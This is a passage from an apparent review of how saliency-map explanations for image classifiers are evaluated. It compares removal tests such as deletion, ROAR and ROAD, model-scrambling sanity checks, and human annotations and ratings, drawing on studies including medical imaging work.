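| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The figures are deletion areas, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine gradients with the transformer's internal attention weights, and HiResCAM is Grad-CAM without the averaging step. With black patches, the 95% confidence interval of every method overlaps that of the random map, so someone who had tried only black would have concluded that none of the methods worked. But Grad-CAM's area is 0.176 lower than the random map's when attention masking is used instead.

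The team concludes that rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed, but their figures support this only in part. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout have the two lowest areas in every column, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The removal method affects the rankings less than it affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one.

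The comparison also depended on whether a map was specific to one diagnosis. Grad-CAM produces a different map for each class, while some attention-based methods produce one map for all classes. When the team averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random map's, so much of its advantage had come from information about the class. The study covers a single model, which was right on only 57% of the test scans. As the team points out, a map should be faithful to a poor model too, but the ranking of methods may differ for a better one.

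### Removing pixels and training again

To separate lost information from unfamiliar pictures, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method.

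They showed why retraining matters using artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so this ranking looked useful. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

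On three large collections of photographs, the popular methods of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking, whether the researchers removed 10% of the pixels or 90%. (Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner.) Two methods did far better than random. Each makes 15 maps from noisy copies of the image. One then averages the squared values, and the other takes the variance of the values.

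However, retraining tests a different network from the one the maps describe. Suppose the original network recognises cows only by their heads, and a faithful map highlights the head. If researchers remove the head from every picture and retrain, the new network can learn to use the body instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide the effect of removing a feature, and they test several levels of removal to find the point where no substitute is left. That helps detect redundancy in the data, but it doesn't show which of the redundant features the original network used.

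A map's ROAR score can also improve without the map containing any more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps using a filter that had no access to the image or the model, so the blurring could remove information about the model but not add any. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

The likely reason is the shape of the hole. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used the model at all:

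| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after removing scattered random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not if the neighbours are missing too. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps whose high values form solid blocks. This may partly explain why two methods did best in the tests by Hooker and colleagues, who remarked that these methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

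### Correcting for the shape of the hole

The hole itself can also reveal the label. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the researchers remove the object. The new network then predicts the label from the position of the grey hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map appears to have failed.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with real data. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and trained networks on the masks alone, which record only where pixels were removed. With the masks from one attribution method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

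Their correction, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all of them together.

Rong and colleagues checked whether the new fill made the results more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first should reduce accuracy quickly, and removing the least important first should reduce it slowly, so a good method should do well on both versions of the test. With a fixed fill colour, the correlation between the two versions' rankings of eight attribution methods was −0.01, which is essentially no agreement. With the new fill, it was 0.61.

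The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cuts the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33 and means the test applies to the original network again.

ROAD does not remove the advantage of blocky maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. A correlation of 0.61 also leaves considerable disagreement, though Rong and colleagues point out that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

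### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, left the image alone and changed the model. If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should look very different once that learning is gone. Their weight test works like this:

1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
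3. Do the same for the next layer back, and continue until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network with the shuffled labels. It memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but could only guess on new ones. They argue that if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps did not explain anything about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

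Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, their maps did not change, no matter how much of the network was random. In the label test, Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat, but for a handwritten zero they still highlighted most of the digit, as a sensible map would.

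Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after many layers had been randomized. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise. But the signs of the map's values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost at once.

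Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop, and even seemed to highlight the features that ought to matter for the class. In a photo of a cow, for example, an edge detector would outline the horns, muzzle and legs, and someone who expects the classifier to use these would probably find the outline a convincing explanation. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias and conclude that looking at maps is not enough to tell whether they depend on the model.

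### Objections to the scrambling tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the images as well as the attribution method. If the image is a handwritten digit on a blank background, a correct map for a trained network will highlight the digit. A correct map for an untrained network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to, so similar maps are not evidence against the method.

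To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two correct maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for a trained one, so its maps do depend on the model in some circumstances. The evidence consists of example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that the maps never depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld add that if both plain gradients and Guided Backprop can pass, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

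Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The maps then count as completely different, which is the best possible result. An attribution method that returned random noise would get an excellent score, and noisy gradient maps benefit for the same reason.

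Binder and colleagues also point out that a partly randomised network keeps some of its trained layers. If the early layers do not respond to a smooth patch of grass, the later layers receive no information about it, so a faithful map will leave the patch blank before and after the test randomises the later layers. Some similarity between the maps is therefore correct, and a method could avoid it only by being less faithful. This defence does not cover the final stage of the test, which randomises every weight. Guided Backprop's maps did not change at that stage either, and only Yona and Greenfeld's objection about the images addresses that result.

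The scrambling tests can also contradict the removal tests. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, but worse than both under scrambling. Both results can be true, because Guided Backprop's maps may highlight places that matter, such as the edges of an object, without containing much information about what the network learned from them.

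### Do the tests agree with one another?

Tests on the model often disagree with each other. Rong and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues that found very low agreement among tests that do not involve retraining. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that deletion, insertion, ROAR and ROAD ranked the same methods differently.

More recent work suggests that agreement depends on which tests are compared. *DocXEval* (2026) calculated rank correlations between faithfulness metrics for models that read documents, across many tasks and attribution methods. Five of the metrics correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with them, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Two others showed no correlation with the rest. These results may not carry over to photographs, because the images were pages of text and layout. Even a strong correlation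 would not prove that the metrics were right, because two tests that both paint pixels black share any error this causes.

Obviously useless maps can do well on some tests. Average Drop, for example, multiplies the image by the saliency map and measures how much the model's confidence falls. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that a map of all 1s can get the best score, because it leaves the image unchanged. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for complicated maps, but the paper constructs naive maps that do well on both measures. The 2025 survey describes a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, that beat leading methods on existing metrics.

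Researchers have responded by choosing their tests more carefully. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues no longer report Average Drop. They use deletion, insertion and localisation scores, but caution that deletion and insertion are imperfect because they rely on inputs the model has never seen. In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) modified the deletion and insertion tests for a network that identifies voices, after finding that the originals sometimes could not distinguish between different maps and were affected by factors unrelated to a map's quality.

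### Which claims can each test support?

Each test supports a fairly specific claim:

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one part | With this filling, the part makes this much difference to the output | Whether a part that makes no difference has a substitute elsewhere in the picture |
| Deletion | The model's output depends on the top-ranked parts taken together | Whether the drop comes from lost evidence or from strange-looking pictures |
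| Insertion | The top-ranked parts are enough for the model to give its answer | Whether the model uses those parts when the whole picture is visible |
| ROAR | The removed pixels held information that a new network could not replace | Whether the original network used it |
| ROAD | As for deletion, with less influence from the colour and shape of the hole | Whether the map scored well only because it was blocky |
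| Scrambling weights or labels | The map depends on what the network learned | Whether the map is correct |

If an attribution method gives the same map for a trained network and one with random weights, on images where the two should differ, nobody should use it to find faults in what the network learned. A bad deletion score is harder to interpret unless a random map does clearly worse than some other method in the same set-up. Otherwise, the values that replaced the deleted pixels may have hidden a real difference, as black patches did in the breast MRI study.

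For judging faithfulness, all of these tests except ROAR have an important advantage over human annotation because they examine the model in question. But they provide only scores, whereas ground truth would be a reference map. One could define the correct map as the one with the best score, which is roughly the target that Schinagl and colleagues gave their network. Deletion and insertion would then have different correct maps, and each could change with the filling. In the example of the cow's head and body, the map that ranks the body last would be fully correct under insertion but among the worst possible under deletion.

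The tests measure the model only partially, and they can replace human judgement only for claims about how the model responds to a stated change. They also don't measure usefulness. *Sparks of Explainability* found that deletion and insertion scores poorly predicted whether maps helped people in practice. To claim that a classifier depends on the grass to recognise a cow, a researcher should remove the grass with several different fillings, report the change for each, and do the same for a random region of the same size and shape. If the cow score falls every time, and falls much less for the random region, the claim is well supported even though no one knows the correct map.

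## Do human annotations and tests on the model agree about the same maps?

If localisation scores and model-sensitivity tests usually agreed, the faults of each would matter less, and researchers could reuse the same object outlines for every new classifier instead of running tests on each one. Several studies have applied both to the same models or saliency maps and found anything from good agreement to almost none.

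The answer depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. Outlines might correctly show which of two classifiers relies more on cows in general, but not in which photographs either of them did so. Someone who wants to know why a classifier got a particular photograph wrong needs a score that is informative about that photograph.

### Overlap and reliance in heart ultrasound

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) studied models that estimate ejection fraction from an ultrasound video of the heart. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. Experts had outlined the ventricle in two frames of each video, when it was fullest and when it was emptiest. A doctor would base the estimate on the ventricle, so a map that highlights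 it looks reassuring.

Han and Kim compared two models on videos of adults. For R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, they made maps with Grad-CAM. For VideoMAE, a transformer, they used a method that combines gradients with attention weights. They kept the top 30% of each map and calculated what fraction of it fell inside the ventricle's outline. Random maps scored the same way gave a chance level of 0.164. R(2+1)D's maps scored 4.20 times this level and VideoMAE's 3.55 times, so both models seem to rely on the ventricle, R(2+1)D slightly more.

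Han and Kim then measured the reliance directly:

1. They recorded the model's estimate for the original video, $\text{EF}_0$.
2. In every frame, they replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound picture, and recorded the new estimate, $\text{EF}_{abl}$.
3. They did the same to a control region, an equal number of cells outside both the ventricle and the area the map highlighted, which gave $\text{EF}_{ctl}$.
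4. They subtracted the effect of the control replacement from the effect of replacing the ventricle:

$$u = |\text{EF}_{abl} - \text{EF}_0| - |\text{EF}_{ctl} - \text{EF}_0|$$

Suppose the original estimate is 60%, and it changes to 48% without the ventricle and to 58% without the control region. Then $u = 12 - 2 = 10$ percentage points. Subtracting the change for the control region accounts for the small disturbance that scrambling any patch of pixels may cause. Han and Kim filled the removed regions with real pixels because a model might respond to a blacked-out region in an ultrasound image, regardless of what it replaced.

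Replacing the ventricle changed R(2+1)D's estimates 6.0 times as much as replacing the control region did, but VideoMAE's only 2.0 times as much. A reader would not have expected this threefold difference from the overlap scores alone, which differed by 18% between the two models. The ratios measure reliance on the ventricle only roughly, because they also depend on how easily the control replacement disturbs each model.

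### Which cases depend on the ventricle?

A model that ignores the ventricle might still rely on something else that the map correctly highlights. The annotation would then be at fault, not the map. To check this, Han and Kim also replaced the part of the highlighted region that lay outside the outline. Either replacement can move the estimate or leave it alone, which sorts the videos into four groups. The table combines the two groups in which the ventricle mattered:

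| What moved the estimate | VideoMAE | R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the ventricle, with or without an effect from the highlighted region | about 35% | about 82% |
| Replacing only the highlighted region | 3% | 5% |
| Neither | 62% | 13% |

The middle row contains the cases in which the map highlighted evidence that the experts' outline left out. These cases are rare, so incomplete annotations do not explain much here.

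The bottom row is a bigger problem for overlap scores. In the 62% of videos where neither replacement moved VideoMAE's estimate, its maps still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times the chance level, almost the same as for all videos. This is possibly because the recordings all use the same standard view of the heart, so the ventricle is probably in a similar place each time. A fixed blob there would also easily beat a random map, as the central blob did in the videos of people handling objects.

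Han and Kim used an AUC to measure how well overlap separates the videos in which the model depends heavily on the ventricle from the rest. The AUC was 0.52 for VideoMAE, which is close to chance, and 0.67 for R(2+1)D. So even for R(2+1)D, which clearly uses the ventricle, overlap is a poor way to identify the videos in which it does.

They conclude that overlap puts models in the right order but understates the difference between them. With only two models, chance alone would give the right order half the time. Their data on children also count against the conclusion. R(2+1)D's overlap was higher for children than for adults (4.71 times chance against 4.20), but its ablation ratio was lower (3.4 against 6.0), so overlap would have put the two groups of patients in the wrong order.

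The ablation gives repeatable results, but they could still be biased. When Han and Kim ran it twice with new random fillings and control regions, its reliability was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 would mean no noise. Blood looks dark on ultrasound and the filling comes from outside the ventricle, so it probably changes the brightness of the ventricle more than that of the control region. The control cells are also chosen at random and may be scattered, while the ventricle is a solid block, which is harder for a model to fill in from its surroundings. Both problems would exaggerate the model's reliance on the ventricle. The test could also understate this reliance because, as Han and Kim point out, a model could get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle. The test would then count the ventricle as unused.

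### Why replacing two frames reversed the answer

The experts outlined the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames that the model receives. Han and Kim tested VideoMAE by replacing the ventricle in just those two frames. This had slightly less effect than replacing the control region, with a ratio of 0.95, and in 95% of videos neither replacement changed the estimate. Alone, this result would suggest that the model does not use the ventricle at all.

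The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, so the model could estimate ejection fraction from them. The same problem arises with the classifier that recognises a cow from either its head or its body, where covering only one of them changes nothing. The saliency maps fit this explanation. Doctors calculate ejection fraction from the frames where the ventricle is fullest and emptiest, but the maps gave these two frames no more weight than the others.

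A conflict between an annotation and a test on the model does not always mean that the annotation is misleading. The overlap scores would have looked completely wrong about VideoMAE under the two-frame test. The full test showed that they correctly indicated that VideoMAE uses the ventricle to some extent, but not how much or when.

### When training moves maps towards the marks

If human annotations and tests on the model measured the same thing, training that improves maps on one should improve them on the other. The brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues is a test of this. During training, it rewarded a network for maps that change in step with the scan. The study used 3,064 scans from 233 patients and repeated the experiment on five splits of the patients.

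| Measure | Ordinary network | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27% | 36% |
| Relevance mass (higher is better) | 11% | 18% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Region removal divides the scan into 70 segments and removes whole segments, starting with those that have the highest average saliency. The insertion and deletion scores changed in opposite directions, and both changes are smaller than the typical variation between splits (0.06 to 0.07), so they may be noise. The pointing game score rose by about 9 percentage points, more than twice the typical variation.

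The disagreements are also larger for some tumour types than in the averages. For meningioma, one of the three types, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 and region removal from 0.44 to 0.53, but insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90. For glioma, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92, while region removal fell from 0.42 to 0.39. The localisation scores rose for all three types.

The ordinary network's maps rarely peaked on pituitary tumours, yet its maps for this type had by far the best deletion and region-removal scores of the three types (0.07 and 0.91). They also had the worst insertion score (0.43). Perhaps the network rarely predicts "pituitary" when a scan is damaged. The probability of that label would then fall quickly whichever pixels the researchers removed, and recover slowly whichever they restored. If so, none of the three scores is good evidence of the quality of these maps.

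Akter and colleagues used one dataset and one random seed. Their five splits show how much the results vary with the patients, but not how much retraining the same network with a different seed would change them. Han and Kim trained VideoMAE three times. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its overlap score varied by 5.7%, about a third of the difference they had found between their two models.

Other kinds of training have improved both measures. *CAMAL* (2026) uses outlines of the relevant objects to train a model's attention. The trained model's attention did better on removal and insertion tests than the attention of an ordinary model or of one trained with an earlier method. The advantage was clearest over the first half of the pixels, which usually covered the object.

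*Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a vision-language model with a reward for well-aligned saliency maps. To test whether the model itself had changed, the study added noise to either the foreground or the background of the test pictures. Compared with the original model, the trained one lost more accuracy when the noise was in the foreground and less when it was in the background, so training had changed what the model relied on. Because this test doesn't use saliency maps, it helps answer whether such training changes what a model relies on or only where the highlights appear, which Baniecki and colleagues' experiment on chest X-rays left open.

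The results may differ because the two methods have different training aims. *CAMAL* trains the model to attend to a specified part of the picture. Consistency training only requires the map to flip when the scan flips, so a map that always highlights the same irrelevant mark on the scan would meet the requirement.

### Treating human attention as a saliency map

A more direct comparison is to test the human annotations themselves on deletion and insertion, as if an attribution method had made them, without using the localisation score. If the annotations are a good substitute for the correct map, they should do well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, ran this test and got opposite results for two tasks.

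The first task was image classification, with 144 ImageNet photographs of 18 kinds of object, such as lions, pizzas and umbrellas. Eye trackers had recorded where people looked while they named the object as fast as they could, and while they typed an explanation of the label for someone with no prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues turned the recordings into smooth attention maps and tested them on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception. The human maps were less faithful than those from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Maps from the explanation task were more faithful than maps from the naming task. The researchers suggest that people look at just enough to name an object, but at everything relevant when they have to explain the label.

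The second task was object detection, in which a model has to find every object of certain kinds and draw a box around it. Liu and colleagues used photographs taken from cars and two detectors, Yolo-v5s and Faster-RCNN. People who knew nothing about how the detectors worked searched the same photographs for vehicles, with 49 people searching one set of 160 pictures and 27 searching another. This time the human maps did better than the existing attribution methods in most of the insertion tests, and in the deletion tests for Yolo-v5s.

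The exception was the deletion test for Faster-RCNN, where two new variants of Grad-CAM did better than the human maps. Liu and colleagues discount this result because the maps for that detector break up into a grid of fragments, which they say distorts the deletion score. That may be right, but they do not apply the same scrutiny to the tests where the human maps did better.

### Why the task might matter

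A classifier can identify a cow partly from the grass, and nothing in the task penalizes this. A detector must also locate the cow, and the grass gives little information about where the animal's edges are. So detection favors relying on the object itself more than classification does, and the object is also where people look when searching for it.

In detection, the human maps were also compared with weaker attribution maps. Grad-CAM averages its gradients over the whole grid, which discards information about location. This may matter little for a photograph with one main object, but for a street with ten cars it produces highlights that barely match any of them. Liu and colleagues take their results to mean that people and detectors use similar information, and that existing attribution methods fail to capture it.

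The test itself may also have contributed to the advantage. For detectors, Liu and colleagues stopped removing or restoring pixels once their total area matched that of all the detected boxes. A map that covers the vehicles and little else is close to ideal under this rule. The same test could be run on a blurred copy of the boxes, made without any human data. If that copy did equally well, the advantage would come from knowing where the vehicles are, not from anything specific to human attention.

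Smoothness is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues built an attribution method that learns to imitate human attention maps by adjusting eight numbers, which control how it weights and blurs the network's internal signals. For detectors, it improved the match with human attention and most of the faithfulness scores. For classifiers, it improved the match but usually made the maps slightly less faithful. The team then switched the components on and off. These are the results for Yolo-v5s, where a higher score is better in every column because the deletion score measures how far the output drops:

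| Version of the method | Similarity to human maps | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned components | 0.36 | 0.448 | 0.010 |
| Blurring only | 0.67 | 0.561 | 0.081 |
| All components | 0.69 | 0.566 | 0.084 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from blurring. Song and colleagues found that blurring a finished map also improves its scores on two other removal tests, even though blurring adds no information about the model. Researchers make human attention maps by blurring raw gaze points, so these maps may do well on the tests partly because they are smooth.

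Even in detection, human attention and tests on the model agreed only on average. Liu and colleagues checked whether the individual maps that looked most like human attention were also the most faithful. For insertion, the correlation was 0.18 for Yolo-v5s and 0.09 for Faster-RCNN. For deletion, it was close to zero for both. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation, so a single map's resemblance to human attention is a very weak indicator of its faithfulness.

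### The same pieces, shown to people and to a network

Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, gave people and a network the same task. They took 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), rooms (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). For each photograph, they made four versions in which only the most important 5% was visible and the rest was black. They chose the visible part in four ways:

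- from the gaze of 25 people who were classifying the photographs
- from shapes that the same people drew around the most relevant area
- from Grad-CAM maps of the network ResNet-152
- from maps of the same network by XRAI, an attribution method that scores whole regions instead of single pixels

In the stricter of two experiments, 24 new participants saw a label and then one of the pieces, and said whether they matched. Wrong labels always came from the most similar category, so a piece of a lighthouse might follow the word "windmill". The network classified the scene from the same pieces, and the researchers counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the network's top five out of 365.

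| Source of the visible 5% | People's errors, objects | Network right, objects | People's errors, landscapes | Network right, landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 35% | 12.9% | 5% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 80% | 10.4% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% | 15.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% | 19.4% | 0% |

Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agree about the two attribution methods. People and the network both did better with XRAI for objects and with Grad-CAM for landscapes. The evidence for objects is reasonable, since Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill without the top, which distinguishes them. The landscape result is weaker because there were only 20 photographs of each type, so 15% against 0% means three photographs against none. Agreement can't be assessed for rooms because the network failed on every piece.

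For the human annotations, tests on people and on the network gave different results. People did equally well with gaze and drawings, and when 32 of them later rated the pieces from 1 to 10, they gave the object pieces 9.4 for gaze and 9.7 for drawings. But the network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from drawings and only 7 from gaze, although the two kinds of piece showed much the same content. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the shape of the gaze pieces, which were often scattered blobs with sharp edges, whereas people could ignore this. They did not test this idea, but it is consistent with the results of removal tests on the shape of holes.

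The drawings also helped the network recognise objects more than either attribution method did, although those methods were meant to explain that network. The experiment, like insertion, shows only which parts of an image are enough for recognition, so it does not establish that the drawings explain the network more faithfully.

The results also changed with the size of the pieces. With 5% visible, people found XRAI's pieces of rooms the hardest, making 16.2% errors against 6.0% with Grad-CAM's. For the network, XRAI became the best source for rooms once about 25% or more was visible. The researchers did not show people larger pieces, so nobody knows whether people's results would have changed too.

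### Do people's ratings follow faithfulness?

Researchers can also show people finished maps and ask for their opinion, instead of asking them to mark or recognise anything. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) presents PASTA, the largest collection of such opinions. It contains 633,000 ratings of explanations made for 1,000 images with 20 methods and several classifiers. The 24 raters, all based in India and aged 19 to 37, were first trained on the methods. Five of them rated each explanation on a scale of 1 to 5. Questions included whether it matched how they would explain the class themselves and whether they could trust it.

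Kazmierczak and colleagues found only weak correlations between people's ratings of saliency maps and an automatic faithfulness score. The score is high if the model's output changes a lot when they alter the pixels the map ranks highest, and changes little when they alter those it ranks lowest. They tried four ways of filling in the altered pixels. The score's correlation with ratings on the first question was 0.11 for black patches and between 0.03 and 0.04 for the other three. No question had a correlation above 0.11, which means the score accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in ratings. The correlations are statistically significant, but with so many ratings almost any correlation would be.

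The ratings correlated more strongly with stability. Maps that changed more when the researchers added noise to the picture got lower ratings, with correlations of about −0.25 to −0.33 for the questions about agreement and trust. Raters also slightly preferred spread-out maps to maps concentrated on a few pixels.

The automatic faithfulness score hardly distinguished the methods, so these results don't show that people's opinions are unrelated to faithfulness. For ResNet-50, every method averaged between 0.11 and 0.15, and for the other two main classifiers every average was 0.02. A score that barely differs between methods can't correlate strongly with people's preferences among them. In at least one case, the small differences run opposite to people's ratings. Of the methods applied to the ordinary ResNet-50, LIME had the highest average faithfulness (0.15) and the lowest average rating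 for agreement (2.51), while FullGrad had a faithfulness of 0.11 and a rating of 3.50.

The question about trust added little to the question about agreement. The average ratings were 2.82 for trust and 2.83 for agreement, and the two were almost identical for every method. The raters apparently trusted a map to the extent that it matched their own explanation. They had little other basis for trust, because all they knew about the model was its prediction and the map.

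Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings, and two of the three ways they used it bear on faithfulness. First, the program chose the map with the best predicted rating for each picture. The average faithfulness of these maps was 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all methods together, so choosing by human preference did not reduce faithfulness. They then changed RISE, the method based on random masks, so that it favoured masks with a high predicted rating. When the changed method ignored the model completely, the predicted rating for one photograph rose from 4.13 to 4.32 and the faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The new map highlighted regions that RISE had not found and omitted others that it had. For a second photograph, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and the faithfulness barely changed. Two photographs are only an illustration, but the risk is clear,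 because nothing in a method that optimises only for human approval keeps its maps faithful to the model.

### Where the two yardsticks converge

| Study | Human measure | Test on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Kim | Overlap with experts' outline of the ventricle | Replacing the ventricle or a control region | Same order for two models on adults, but overlap hardly predicts individual cases |
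| Akter and colleagues | Radiologists' tumour outlines | Insertion, deletion, region removal | Localisation rose, the tests gave mixed results |
| Liu and colleagues, classification | Gaze while naming or explaining | Deletion and insertion | Human maps less faithful than Grad-CAM |
| Liu and colleagues, detection | Gaze while searching for vehicles | Deletion and insertion | Human maps more faithful than existing methods in most tests |
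| Müller and colleagues | People's recognition and ratings of small pieces | The network's recognition of the same pieces | Similar for attribution methods, different for gaze and drawings |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | Ratings of finished maps | Faithfulness score with four fillings | Correlations of 0.11 at most |

Human annotations and tests on the model agree most when the task forces the model to use the region that people mark, as detection does to some extent, or when training pushes the model towards that region. They also agree more on averages over many images than on single images. This makes sense if the model relies on the object most of the time, because people's marks then describe its usual behaviour. The marks are most likely to mislead in unusual cases, such as when a classifier recognises a cow by the grass around it, and these are also the cases where a saliency map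 is most useful.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that a method can do well on both localisation and removal tests while being largely independent of the model it is supposed to explain, so good results on both do not prove that a map is right. For example, if the model relies on the cow in an image, a program that outlines any cow would pass both tests without using the model. The researchers therefore also randomise the model's weights and check that the maps change.

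Researchers can also use a test on the model to decide which human annotations to rely on. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) starts from experts' marks on chest X-rays and uses image-editing software to change only the marked region, to check the effect on the model's answer. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly, on the grounds that nobody can say where the evidence for a wrong answer should be, so it leaves out the mistakes that people most want explained. The approach also needs many expert marks and software that can edit one region realistically, and chest X-rays are the only type of medical image for which both are publicly available.

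## Do the maps people find convincing help them understand the model?

PASTA's raters trusted a map about as much as they agreed with it, but a map that looks right may still teach people nothing about the model. Researchers can also use human judgement differently: they give people a map, set them a task and count how often they succeed. Nobody has to say whether the map looks right. Most of these experiments use one of three tasks:

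- predicting what the model will say about a picture
- spotting when the model's answer is wrong
- labelling pictures faster or more accurately with the map's help

Researchers can check the answers to all of these. They can run a classifier on a new photograph of a cow and record its output, even though they have no correct saliency map for that photograph.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested more directly whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. For some networks the captions reliably named the object, and for others they were random words. The team could then estimate whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption by testing it on pictures without captions.

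Fifty online workers looked at maps from two attribution methods and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their confidence was high about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method led workers to the correct answer, the other did not, so some of the maps did help, but the workers had no way of knowing which method to trust.

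### Predicting the model's output

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new picture. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a VGG16 network would report a particular object, which was a cat in half the cases and a horse in the other half. To prepare, they studied 12 similar photographs and the network's results, half of which were wrong. Some participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels.

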